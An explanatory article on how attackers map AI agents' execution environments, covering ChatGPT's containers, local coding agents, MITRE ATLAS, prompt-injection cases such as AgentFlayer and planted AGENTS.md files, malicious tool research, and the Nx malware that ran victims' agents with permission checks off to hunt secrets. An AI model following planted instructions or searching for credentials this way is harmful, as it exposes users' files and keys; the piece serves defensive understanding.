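# Reconnaissance of AI agents' execution environments

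## Agent execution environments and the meaning of reconnaissance

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running code, reading files or calling other software. Its execution environment is the machine, container or folder where the code and tools run, along with everything they can reach. In computer security, reconnaissance means gathering information about a target to plan an attack on it. When the target is an agent, useful information includes the folders its code can access, the programs running beside it, the settings it starts with and the outside services it can call. Attackers want the same information about ordinary servers, but with an agent, an outsider can often get it by asking the agent or by leaving text where the agent will read it.

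### One spreadsheet, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of last year's sales to ChatGPT and asks for totals by region and a chart. Language models are unreliable at long sums, so the model writes a short Python program to do the arithmetic. OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT* describes where such programs run as a "stateful Jupyter notebook environment". Jupyter is software that runs code one piece at a time, and "stateful" means that data loaded in one step stays in memory for the next. The user gets back a table, a chart and perhaps a new spreadsheet.

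*Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, by Sean Park of Trend Micro, gives the fullest description of an earlier version of the system ChatGPT used to run code. Trend Micro sells security products and so has some reason to stress danger, but the paper's account of the layout is plain description. A container started when the user uploaded the spreadsheet or when ChatGPT first needed to run code. The container was a closed-off part of a server with its own files and processes, running Debian Linux. Inside it, a small web server handled all traffic with the rest of ChatGPT. It saved the user's spreadsheet in a folder named /mnt/data, passed the model's Python code to the Jupyter kernel (the process that executes the code), and sent back the result. Any chart or new workbook the code saved also went into /mnt/data, and the web server sent it to the user.

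Park worked out some of this from inside the container, by getting ChatGPT to list the running processes in a conversation, and deduced the wider architecture from the functions of the web server. This is an outsider's reconstruction, and it is getting old, since the tests date back to June 2024.

If the spreadsheet is named sales.xlsx, its path (the file's address) is /mnt/data/sales.xlsx. A listing of /mnt/data shows the names of the files and folders there but not their contents, so someone who sees it learns that a sales file exists but not what figures it contains. The run can also leave artifacts, which are files left over from using or building a system, such as caches, logs, transcripts and compiled programs. In the design that Park studied, these were short-lived because the container reset when the user's session ended, though a session could last several hours.

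The container is a sandbox, an execution environment isolated so that code inside it cannot harm anything outside. The isolation follows trust boundaries, which data or commands should cross only with permission. One boundary separates this user's container from other users' containers, and another separates it from the open internet. Egress is any route by which data can leave the environment. Some egress is wanted, such as returning the chart to the user. According to OpenAI, the Python environment cannot make external web requests, which closes the most obvious unwanted route.

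Suppose the spreadsheet came from a supplier, and one cell contains a sentence written for the agent. If the agent follows it as though the user had typed it, the supplier has carried out a prompt injection. The term covers any text in a document, web page or tool result that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. The supplier has no access to the buyer's account, but may now be able to run code of its choice alongside the buyer's files. How much harm that code can do depends on what else it can reach and what outbound network access it has.

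### A layout that keeps changing

By January 2026 the container could do much more. The programmer Simon Willison could find no documentation of the changes, so he identified them by experiment. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, reported that the model could run commands directly in Bash. Bash is the usual command line on Linux, so the model could run almost any command a person could type at the machine. It could also run code in JavaScript and nine other newly supported languages, install extra software packages, and download files from the web to a chosen path in the container. When Willison asked about air quality in Los Angeles, it found an Excel file online, downloaded it and analysed it with Python. A free account had the same features.

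It was unclear how the packages could be installed, because the container still could not make outbound requests. Willison asked the agent to explore its own environment, and it reported settings that pointed the package installers to a proxy, an intermediary server inside OpenAI's network. The settings also listed sources for Rust and Docker, which the container did not have, and Willison took these as a possible clue to coming features. Without attacking anything, a curious user had learned the name of an internal server, an account name for it and a hint of OpenAI's plans.

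A tool that fetches files from the web might also leak data, since a web address can contain data. Willison tested whether a prompt injection could leak private text in the address of a download. It failed because the download tool accepted only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. A separate browsing tool allowed a short made-up address but blocked a longer one that contained earlier messages. Willison thought the arrangement was safe, but wondered whether it would hold against an experienced security researcher. That doubt seems right, because a few trials by one person can't rule out a leak.

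Seven months later, Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, found that package installation no longer seemed to work in ordinary chats. Each chat got a fresh file system that no other chat could open. The folder for user files remained after these changes. In September 2026, people on the OpenAI community forum complained that attachments sometimes failed to appear in /mnt/data, the path Park had described.

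Meanwhile OpenAI had added a second, much less restricted environment. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks across a user's apps and files, on July 9, 2026. Willison found that when Work runs in the cloud, its code can reach the internet, apparently without restriction unless someone sets a list of permitted sites. Anthropic's comparable container for Claude falls between OpenAI's two environments in network access. It can install packages and copy code from the hosting site GitHub, but little else. Each Work session has its own scratch folder, and the folders persist. Willison had accumulated 171 of them, and an edit in one running session showed up immediately in the others.

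*Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026), another reconstruction from outside, traces what happens to an uploaded file. The file is kept as a working copy in the task's folder and as an item in the user's Library, which the agent can reach only through dedicated tools. The two copies do not synchronise. Shlok also found that an agent does not enter other tasks' folders on its own, but can search and modify them when explicitly instructed to.

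In an ordinary chat, the sales spreadsheet sits in a container that holds little else of the user's and has no open internet connection. In Work, it may be stored alongside everything the user has done there since July, on a machine that can send data out. OpenAI plans to merge Chat and Work by the end of 2026, according to Shlok, so the Work arrangement may become the normal one. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a later step in the same direction, always-on agents called "dots" that each have their own computer.

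### Agents on the user's own computer

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex can work directly on a developer's laptop instead of in a hosted container. The laptop is then its execution environment, including the project folder and, unless something restricts the agent's access, the rest of the home folder, where people keep documents and programs keep settings. The environment often also includes credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that software uses to log in to other services.

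Artifacts also last longer here. In February 2026 Willison lost a prototype from a temporary folder when his computer crashed, then found all of its code in the session logs that Claude Code keeps in the home folder. The agent could rebuild the missing feature from those logs. Anyone else who could read that folder could use them too.

The provider sets the main trust boundary for a hosted container, but on a laptop much of that responsibility falls to the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* advises people who open a local folder in the desktop app to grant access only to the files the task needs. It adds that messages and task context may end up in the cloud even when the work runs locally. The web and mobile versions of Work cannot directly open files on the user's computer.

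The makers of these agents also supply sandboxes for local use. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one for Codex, which runs commands on the user's machine within file and network limits that the user controls. Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, it covers shell commands and not the agent's own file tools, hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments), or MCP servers (programs that connect an agent to other tools and data). Blocking shell access to a folder therefore does not necessarily keep the agent out of it.

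In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) takes a stricter approach with three prototypes that run every command from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi inside a separate Linux system. That system can access only the folders and internet hosts that the user has allowed.

A local agent can therefore see different things on different users' machines, even when those users have the same product. By contrast, the layout of ChatGPT's container is probably much the same for everyone, and an attacker can study it from a free account. A listing of somebody's home folder is harder to get, but it can reveal which projects that person works on, which services they use, and where their keys are likely to be.

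### Reconnaissance and Discovery in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It sorts attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, and techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. Reconnaissance and discovery are both tactics for gathering information. During reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about an AI system before entering it, in order to plan later operations. MITRE calls discovery "post-compromise", meaning that the attacker already has a foothold and is learning what is near the entry point and what they can control.

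The supplier with the doctored spreadsheet could do both Reconnaissance and Discovery. Opening a ChatGPT account to find out where uploads go, before writing the injected sentence into the cell, is Reconnaissance. If that sentence then makes the buyer's agent list the files in its folder, the supplier is doing Discovery.

MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* describes the technique closest to the subject, in which an attacker finds out how an agent is set up, including the tools and services it has. The attacker can open the agent's configuration files or the control panel where its owner manages it, or ask the agent what tools it has.

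MITRE lists four narrower techniques under this one. *Embedded Knowledge* covers the data sources an agent can consult, which may hold customer records, internal policies or even credentials. Knowing what these sources are helps an attacker understand the agent's role and pick the most valuable targets. *Tool Definitions* covers what the agent can do. A tool that reads SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, reveals a source of data, and a tool that sends email reveals a way to get data out. Each tool also adds to the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker could try to enter a system, take data from it or change it.

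The remaining two are in MITRE's main catalogue. Activation triggers are the events that start an agent, such as an incoming email or a new document, and an outsider who knows them may be able to start the agent remotely. Call chains are sequences of calls in the agent's software that lead from a user's input, or the model's output, to a function that executes code. MITRE lists the theft of credentials from an agent's configuration separately, and notes that people often leave keys in poorly protected files for convenience.

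In his January experiments, Willison asked ChatGPT to list its tools. It named one that runs commands in its container and one that downloads files into it, along with read-only search of the user's Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts. A model can be wrong about its own tools, and Willison checked the download tool against a web server's logs. Such a list would show an attacker which actions the agent can take and which data it can reach, the two halves of MITRE's entry on tools.

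The catalogue has its own slant, since MITRE adapted its first agent-focused entries with Zenity, a firm that sells security for AI agents. MITRE grades the configuration technique and its four sub-entries "Demonstrated", but it grades the theft of data through an agent's tools "Realized". An entry in ATLAS is good evidence that a technique works, but little evidence of how often criminals use it.

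The line between Reconnaissance and Discovery is also less firm for agents. In one entry, MITRE gives finding out an agent's configuration as an example of Discovery, which takes place after entry. In another, on planting prompts through public-facing applications such as email or a help desk, MITRE notes that attackers may use the same technique to refine their targeting while they are still choosing where to plant the prompt. Similarly, a stranger who asks a customer-service agent what it can look up may be planning an attack or may already be exploiting the access the agent gives to the public, and the question would be worded the same way in both cases.

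"Reconnaissance" here covers both stages, because one question to an agent can serve as either. Both lower an attacker's discovery burden, which is the attempts, time and risk of being noticed involved in finding something worth attacking. Neither requires a vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone break a security rule the system should enforce), because many agents will describe their tools and folders to anyone with permission to talk to them.

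## How attackers come to see inside an environment

How much of an agent's environment an attacker can see depends mostly on how the attacker reaches the agent. Someone with access to a chat window can ask the agent about its environment. An attacker who plants instructions in a document needs the agent to read the document, follow the instructions and send something back. An attacker who makes a tool needs somebody to install it, but may then see more than any other kind of attacker. Someone scanning the internet starts with no access and looks for agents whose owners left them open.

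### A user who asks

Many companies put an AI assistant on their public website, where any visitor can ask it about itself. In 2026 Akamai, a web delivery and security company, measured how much these assistants reveal. Its researchers tested assistants on more than 170 hosts from Cisco's list of the 500,000 most popular domains. They asked single, plain questions, used no tricks and did not try to extract real secrets. All of the assistants came from specialist chatbot vendors, which Akamai expected to protect their products better than companies that build their own.

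Questions about what the assistant could do succeeded in 85% of cases, compared with 54% for questions about whether it could search documents or a knowledge base and 40% for questions about what it was not allowed to do.

Akamai counted a prompt as having "succeeded" if the assistant answered the question, whether the answer was yes or no. On document search, every counted answer was yes. When the researchers asked whether the assistant had access to private data such as customer records, payments or credentials, 73% of the prompts "succeeded", but every answer was no. When they asked whether it could act through connected systems, 45% of the replies answered the question, and 24% of those answers, or about one in nine of all replies, said it could.

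Some of the percentages also apply only to subsets. The 73% comes from a group that Akamai reviewed for its knowledge-base questions. In the same group, 56% answered when asked whether the platform could automatically take in material from systems such as support tickets, and 37% of those answers were yes. A yes is useful to an attacker because it suggests where to leave text that the assistant may later read. Akamai asked a smaller subset to list their tools, and half of the replies contained something like a list.

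Akamai calls its results a lower bound because a patient attacker could ask follow-up questions. That is fair for how much assistants will disclose, but their answers can still be wrong. In some cases the researchers reviewed by hand, the assistant reported having no sensitive data even though the jobs it described required some. Akamai thinks the model's safety training hid the data, but the model may instead have lacked information about what its tools could fetch. Either way, the denial is unreliable for both attackers and defenders.

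Akamai also uses the study to advertise its product Firewall for AI as a way to detect this kind of questioning, which gives the company a reason to count ordinary helpfulness as exposure. Much of the 85% is probably ordinary helpfulness, such as a shop's AI assistant telling customers it can check an order.

*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, shows how an attacker could combine an agent's answers into an attack. Amit targeted a fictional travel agent called Varda. Amit inferred Varda's booking rules from its answers and refusals, obtained the names of its tools, and learned what a payment record looked like by making a legitimate purchase. Amit then used this information to forge a payment record inside the conversation, and Varda issued a ticket that nobody had paid for. The flight-booking server never checked the payment against the payments database,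 and doing so would have stopped the attack however much Amit had learned. Because Amit designed both the target and the attack, the case doesn't show how many real booking systems have the same gap.

An agent that runs code can show its user far more than a website assistant can. Park and Willison both used ChatGPT's container to learn about its processes or settings, and researchers at 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI, explored it too. Program output is better evidence than a model's description of itself, although the model can still misreport that output. The user sees only their own container this way, and cannot reach other people's files by asking unless another flaw breaks the trust boundary between them.

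### The author of a document

An attacker who writes an email, web page or spreadsheet for an agent to read is outside the conversation and cannot see the agent's replies. To learn anything, the attacker needs the text to reach the agent, the agent to follow the instructions in it, and an outbound channel to carry the answer back.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a case that combines all of this. Zenity Labs is the research arm of Zenity, the agent-security firm that worked with MITRE on ATLAS. Its researchers built a simpler copy of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents without writing code. Microsoft had shown the original in a video in October 2024. The copy read every email that arrived in a service inbox, looked up which employee handled the customer's account, fetched the customer's records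 from Salesforce and wrote to the employee, all without human approval.

The researchers then emailed a prompt injection to the inbox, as an outsider would, and the agent replied with the names of its knowledge sources. When they sent a second email, it listed all its tools, including an internal Copilot Studio search tool that the researchers had not added. They now knew that the agent could read customer records and send email, which is most of what an attacker would need to plan a theft.

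These emails returned the names of things but no customer data. They depended on the agent accepting mail from strangers and being able to reply to them. If the agent had been able to write only to the company's own staff, the injection might still have worked, but the attacker would have received nothing. The supplier with the doctored spreadsheet has the same problem getting information back from an ordinary ChatGPT chat, though less so from ChatGPT Work, which has open internet access.

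Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft in February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March, issued a fix in April and paid a bounty. The testers had used their own agent, and the same email is unlikely to work today. But people keep building agents that read messages from strangers and can reply, and an outsider can try other wording on each of them.

### The maker of an installed tool

Agents get many of their abilities from tools that outsiders publish on public platforms. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such platform, mcp.so, had more than 20,000 tools about a year after its launch, and that another, skillsmp, had more than 934,000 within months. Each tool has a name and description, which the agent reads when choosing a tool, and code, which runs when the agent calls the tool.

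A tool's maker can see inside the environment through the tool's code or through the arguments, the input data the agent passes in each call. Code that runs on the user's machine inherits the agent's access to files, so it can read any stored memories, documents and credentials that the agent can. It does not normally have access to the user's prompt or the agent's earlier steps, which are in the model's working context, unless the agent includes them in the arguments. A tool that runs on its maker's own server receives only the arguments.

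MalTool covers the code of malicious tools. Hu and colleagues defined 13 harmful behaviours, among them sending local files to a remote server, searching for credentials, deleting files and encrypting them. They had a coding model write tools for each behaviour, ran every candidate in a test environment, and kept it only if it did the intended harm and differed enough from those already accepted. This produced 100 tools per behaviour, or 1,300 in all. They also collected 10,573 real tools from three platforms, hid malicious code in 5,727 of them and kept the rest as harmless controls. Commercial models with their safety training intact still wrote the malicious tools, at an average cost of one to three cents each.

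Existing scanners did not reliably separate malicious tools from harmless ones. VirusTotal, which pools the results of many antivirus programs, missed nearly all of the malicious tools. Hu and colleagues then combined six scanners and counted a tool as malicious if any of them flagged it. This missed only 4% of the simple file-stealing tools and 7.5% of those hidden inside real tools. But it also flagged between 51% and 82% of the harmless code repositories, depending on what the software was for, so a platform that blocked every flagged repository would lose most of its catalogue.

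To check that a tool could steal a file, the researchers placed a file at the path where the tool would look. They also fixed any file paths in advance when they hid malicious code in real tools. The tests therefore show that a tool can read and send a file once it has the path, but not whether it could find anything valuable on a stranger's laptop. Credentials are an easier target because developers commonly keep them in a file with the standard name .env. For most other files, the tool's maker has to know the layout already or make the tool search, which takes time and may attract notice.

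*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how an attacker can get an agent to pass its context to a malicious tool as arguments. Stealing context this way takes three steps: the agent chooses the tool, the agent passes it the context, and the tool's code sends the context to the attacker. Earlier work had mostly dealt with the first and third steps. Jia and colleagues found a way to make the agent pass the context using only the tool's name and description.

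The attacker in their design cannot see the victim's machine, but can practise on a copy of the same agent. The researchers trained a small language model to write names and descriptions for a malicious tool, and tested them on 800 simulated users, each with a request, a short conversation history and three to five harmless tools. An attempt scored 0 if the agent ignored the malicious tool and 1 + A otherwise, where A measures, from 0 to 1, how well the data passed to the tool matched the user's context. For prompts and conversations, half of A came from the wording, computed as 1 − (word edits between the two texts ÷ length of the longer text), and half from how close the texts were in length. For tool lists, A was the share of the user's tools that appeared in that data.

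The researchers then tested the results on 200 new simulated users. The agent chose the malicious tool in 92% of cases when the target was the user's prompt, 89% when it was the conversation history and 86% when it was the list of tools. When the agent chose the tool, the arguments reproduced prompts almost word for word and conversations with moderate changes. For tool lists, the arguments named on average about 65% of the user's tools, and about a quarter of the tool names in them did not belong to that user. An attacker who gets a tool list this way has to allow for errors, just like one who asks a chatbot.

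With six other models, the agent chose the malicious tool less often, in between 56% and 85% of cases. The most realistic test used Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 tools, one of them malicious. The agent chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases. Jia and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow tool descriptions more faithfully. The Claude Code result is some evidence against this, although the larger choice of tools may explain some of the drop. Even a 22% rate would worry a user, because the agent could choose an installed tool in any task.

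File permissions don't stop this attack, because the agent itself hands over the information. Four detectors that inspect tool descriptions missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious ones, which read like ordinary product text and contain no obvious instruction to misbehave. However, the agent usually called the malicious tool first and then called no others, so the malicious tool didn't receive what other tools would have returned, such as the text of a file.

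Both papers come from university researchers who don't sell a scanner, but the teams overlap, so the papers are not independent. Both also assume the user has already installed the tool, so how much these percentages matter in practice depends on how often people install malicious tools.

### Someone scanning the internet

An agent that serves the public needs a web address, and addresses tend to follow patterns. Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* looked for agents made with Copilot Studio, which gives each one a demonstration page. The page's address has several parts. Outsiders could often work out one part from the company's domain name, many builders kept a short default code for another, and the agents' names often used common words. Trying likely combinations turned up tens of thousands of agents. The server's responses also showed whether an agent was open to everyone, required a login or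 did not exist.

The researchers could learn little about an agent from its address alone, so they questioned the open agents, with the same access as any other user. One agent revealed the business actions it could carry out, and another exposed a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company. Zenity Labs traces such leaks to builders who attach documents directly to an agent and let anyone retrieve them without logging in. It also notes that a public agent is not necessarily vulnerable.

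A login requirement stops most of this. Microsoft made one the default for Copilot Studio after an earlier Zenity talk on the product's weaknesses. Builders can still turn it off, and Microsoft (2026) reports that it repeatedly sees agents "shared too broadly" or open without authentication. Microsoft was promoting its own security software, but it has little reason to exaggerate the faults of agents built on its platform.

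Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It* describes ways to find agents without contacting them first. Companies often embed an agent in their web pages, which creates a link between the page and the service that runs the agent. Some search engines specialise in such links, and one search listed about 5,000 Copilot Studio demonstration pages. Users of OpenAI's Agent Builder host their agents themselves, and many kept names from OpenAI's starter projects. Some hosting services turn those names into web addresses, so the researchers were able to find working agents by trying variations on the names. One agent gave them a knowledge file containing personal data without requiring a login.

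Tool servers are even easier to find, because their owners advertise them. The official registry of MCP servers publishes the addresses of some of the servers it lists. Services that continually scan the internet find others that nobody meant to advertise. Zenity Labs found one server that offered both agent and database functions, apparently without requiring callers to authenticate.

The work described so far was research, but evidence about real attackers comes mainly from decoys, servers that security companies set up to attract intruders and record what they do. GreyNoise, a company that sells data on internet scanning, recorded 80,469 sessions from two internet addresses over eleven days, starting on December 28, 2025. The sessions probed for more than 73 model endpoints, the addresses where software sends requests to an AI model. Most of the messages were greetings or trivia questions,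 probably chosen to find out which model answered without setting off an alarm. GreyNoise judged that a professional was building a list of targets, partly because both addresses had previously been used to exploit known flaws. The attacker probably wanted to use somebody's paid model access for free. A scan like this shows that a model is there and perhaps which one, but it reveals nothing about the files behind it.

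An attacker who reaches an open tool server can learn from its tool descriptions which tools return credentials. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a decoy that Amazon Web Services (AWS) disguised as an MCP server, with fake tools that appeared to fetch cloud credentials and run commands. A visitor requested the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, picked out the one that returned credentials. Within ten seconds it had tested the credentials and opened a second connection. It then began mapping storage, user accounts and other cloud services.

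AWS has moderate confidence that the visitor to its decoy server was an autonomous AI agent. According to *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* (Antipov, 2026), AWS reasoned that an ordinary script could have worked as fast but could not have used tools it had never seen before. If AWS is right, the descriptions that help a legitimate agent choose a tool are just as useful to a hostile one. The decoy held nothing real, and AWS had baited it with what an intruder would want, so the case doesn't show how often scans find real servers that offer an intruder this much.

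Other decoys have caught similar activity. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports credential theft, command execution and prompt injection against decoys run by the security company Wiz. In October 2026 Sekoia, another security company, described an attacker who broke into a decoy of Flowise, a platform for building agents, stole its credentials and tried to use its AI agent to help with further attacks.

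Scanning alone rarely reveals the files or processes on a machine. To see them, an attacker usually needs an agent that will describe them or a flaw in an exposed program. HoneyLabs' *Exposed Vite dev servers are being hunted for .env files* describes a November 2026 example involving Vite, a program that web developers use to preview their work. A bug in Vite let outsiders run code, and attackers began exploiting it five days after it was patched. Their code looked for .env files, cloud credentials and .claude.json (a settings file for Claude Code), and searched every running process for keys. Malware with this access can also use the victim's own agent to help with the search. Developers who had installed the patch or kept the preview server off the internet would not have been exposed to this attack.

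The table below gives the most that each position can normally reveal. An agent with fewer abilities, or one with tighter limits, shows less.

| Attacker's position | Tools | File names | File contents | Processes | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who asks | Whatever the assistant describes, with possible errors | Those in the user's own environment, if the agent can list files | The user's own files and any documents the agent may retrieve | Those in the user's own environment, if the agent can run commands | Settings and reachable services, if the agent can run commands |
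| Author of a document | Whatever the agent can send back | Same, including names of knowledge sources | Same, if the agent can read the files | Same, if the agent can run commands | Same, if the agent can run commands |
| Maker of an installed tool | Those the agent names in its arguments or stores in readable files | Everything the agent can list, if the tool runs locally | Everything the agent can read, if the tool runs locally; otherwise only what the agent passes on | Those visible to the agent's account, if the tool runs locally | Whatever the machine running the tool can reach |
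| Someone scanning the internet | Those on open tool servers, or that an open agent describes | Few, unless an open agent or a flaw reveals them | Documents attached to open agents; others only through a flaw | None without a flaw or an open tool that runs commands | Public addresses, exposed services and whether they require a login |

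## How knowing the layout shortens an attacker's search

An attacker who gets into an environment still has to find something worth taking. Simple arithmetic shows how much a listing shortens that search and when it barely helps.

### The arithmetic of a search

Suppose an attacker wants one file that is equally likely to be at any of N paths. If the attacker tries the paths one at a time without repeats, it takes (N + 1)/2 tries on average to open the file, or 500.5 tries for 1,000 paths. With a listing, the attacker finds the file's name and then opens the file, which takes two steps however large N is. The listing provides log₂ N bits of information, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one path, or about 10 for 1,000 paths.

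Each step also carries some risk. Let p be the chance that a defender notices any one step and ends the attack. If the right path is the k-th one tried, the attacker reaches it unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaged over all N positions, the chance of success is

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)^N) ÷ (N × p)

If each step carries a 1% chance of being detected, an attacker who tries 1,000 paths blindly finds the right one unnoticed about 10% of the time. An attacker who first lists the paths and then reads the right one succeeds 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99).

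Few attackers start out knowing so little, and the listing helps much less if they already have a good short list of likely paths. Suppose an attacker has ten such paths, with an 80% chance that the file is at one of them, and tries those before the other 990. The average falls to 105.5 tries, and the chance of unnoticed success rises to 78%. A cautious attacker who gives up after those ten would still succeed 76% of the time and be caught only 6% of the time.

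Error messages can help almost as much. If a program returns "permission denied" for a file that exists and "not found" for one that doesn't, the attacker learns that a file is there without being able to open it. Messages about folders are even more useful, because they let the attacker search one level at a time. Suppose the 1,000 paths come from ten possible folders, ten subfolders in each and ten file names in each of those, and only the right ones exist. Finding the right name at each level takes 5.5 tries on average, so the whole search takes an average of 16.5.

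| Attacker's method | Average steps if nobody intervenes | Success without being noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search of 1,000 paths | 500.5 | 10% |
| Ten likely paths first, then the rest | 105.5 | 78% |
| One level at a time, guided by error messages | 16.5 | 85% |
| Listing, then reading | 2 | 98% |

These figures assume that only one file matters, that its name identifies it, and that every step is equally risky. A request for a listing may well look more suspicious than an attempt to open one file. Requesting the listing is still better than searching blindly unless defenders notice the request about 90% of the time. For the attacker with the short list, that threshold is about 22%.

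The most important assumption is that every guess is a separate step. A program running inside the environment can test 1,000 paths in well under a second, and if a defender sees that as one event, blind search succeeds 99% of the time and the listing adds almost nothing. The listing helps more when each guess needs its own message, document or tool call. The supplier with the doctored spreadsheet might get one attempt per spreadsheet, so a known path helps them a great deal, whereas it mostly saves time for malware already running on a laptop.

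### What an attacker can know in advance

Many of the locations an attacker would check first are publicly known, because software makers document default locations so that users can find their files and settings. Examples include ChatGPT's /mnt/data folder and the .env files that hold developers' credentials.

Default paths also help an attacker who wants to plant a file instead of reading one. Forkast describes a June 2026 campaign, the Miasma worm, in which someone used a contributor's compromised account to add five files to a Microsoft Azure code repository. Four of them were at the standard configuration paths of different AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Gemini's command-line tool and Cursor, and all four led to the same credential-stealing program. The attacker did not need to know which of these tools a developer used, because four small files covered them all.

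An attacker can often learn what the documentation leaves out from a copy of the same product. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) attacked six coding agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, in two phases. They first ran the victim's version of each agent on their own machine and used a malicious tool to extract its hidden instructions and the descriptions of its built-in tools. They then tailored an attack to each agent. These attacks assumed that the victim had connected to the attacker's tool, and they got all six agents to run commands the attacker chose. The victim sees nothing of the first phase, so under the model those steps carry no risk. Researchers who examined the Microsoft 365 Copilot sandbox practised on a rented replica for similar reasons.

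With random file names, an attacker can't work from a short list of likely names. A version 4 UUID, a common type of random identifier, has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. At a billion guesses a second, finding a particular one would take about 80 billion billion years on average. But listing the directory reveals the name in a single step. Because a random name gives no clue to the file's contents, an attacker who sees 20 such files may have to open about ten to find the right one. With a 1% risk of detection per step, the attacker would still succeed unnoticed 89% of the time.

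### The Nx malware and the victims' own agents

Personal laptops don't share a single layout that an attacker could learn in advance. In August 2025, attackers tried to get around this by asking AI agents already installed on their victims' machines to do the searching.

The attackers compromised Nx, a set of software build tools installed about 6 million times a week. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' post-mortem, that they exploited a flaw in the project's GitHub automation, stole its publishing token, and put malicious versions on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. The versions stayed up for four hours on August 26. According to the maintainers' advisory, which the vulnerability database OSV reproduces in *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), somebody pointed out the flaw on X within hours of its introduction. The team removed it from the main branch the next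 day, but it remained in outdated branches, where the attackers used it two days later.

Installing a malicious version of Nx ran a script that collected credentials and file paths and posted them to a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. Some victims had never chosen to use Nx. An Nx extension for VS Code installed the latest version just to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the script.

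The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with its permission checks turned off and asked for a list of files that might be valuable. The agent was only meant to do reconnaissance by writing down paths, and the malware would then take the files itself. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports at least three versions of the request, which the attackers published within about two hours. One named the folders to start from and the usual file names of keys and cryptocurrency wallets, so the attackers were still narrowing the search themselves. Another described the job as an authorised security test, and that phrase led some models to refuse.

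The AI search led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. More than 20,000 files leaked this way, and they contained fewer than 100 different working secrets. About half of the victims in Wiz's sample had an AI agent installed, and many installations had run out of credit or lacked a working login. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its runs. Gemini's default restriction to the project folder stopped almost a quarter of its runs. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

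GitGuardian (2025), which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, got a similar result from its own copy of the data. It found an AI tool on only 33% of the compromised systems. Of the 366 systems where the malware tried to use an AI tool, 95 produced the requested list.

The attack still did a lot of damage. GitGuardian counted 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of the public repositories, and about half of them still worked when it checked. Most of these were probably stolen without the help of the AI search. The malware's ordinary code had taken GitHub and npm tokens and environment variables (settings that programs read when they start, often including keys) directly, because it already contained instructions for getting them.

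The attackers then used the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 such repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767, containing 11,168 working secrets. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, and their totals differ substantially, but they agree on how rarely the AI search worked.

The Nx case therefore gives more reason to worry about default locations than about AI-assisted search. That could change, because today's agents are much stronger than those of 2025, and one that agreed to help would probably search a home folder far better. It is harder to guess whether today's agents would refuse more often.

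### Instructions planted in the Downloads folder

Coding agents look for standing instructions in the folder where they start, usually in a text file with a fixed name. AGENTS.md is the shared format. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), since September 2026 Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md if its own instruction file, CLAUDE.md, is missing. Normally the file belongs to a project, and the user or a colleague wrote it.

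On October 22, 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it contained instructions for the agent to install a software package already known to be malware. The company's monitoring software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. Nobody knows how the file got there.

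Forever Security suspects the malicious file came from a web page, because a page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and choose its name and contents. Its researchers built such a page and reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code, testing Codex with the real malicious file in an isolated virtual machine. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts (*AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*, 2026), and Claude Code did so in about half (rulestack, *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*, 2026).

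An attacker who uses this method doesn't have to find anything on the victim's computer, because the browser determines the folder and the agent's maker determines the file name. It is uncertain whether the user will ever start an agent in that folder, but Forever Security says about half of its customers do, and it recorded more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions that began in Downloads. The company sells monitoring for agents, and its customers are mostly organisations, so one careless employee may be enough to put a customer in that half. The only known real case is the one file, and delivery by web page is so far only a researchers' demonstration.

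### Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

Several experiments have measured whether knowledge of the target makes prompt injection more successful. In most of them it helped only a little, partly because the researchers put the injected text where the agent would read it, so the attacker had no search to shorten.

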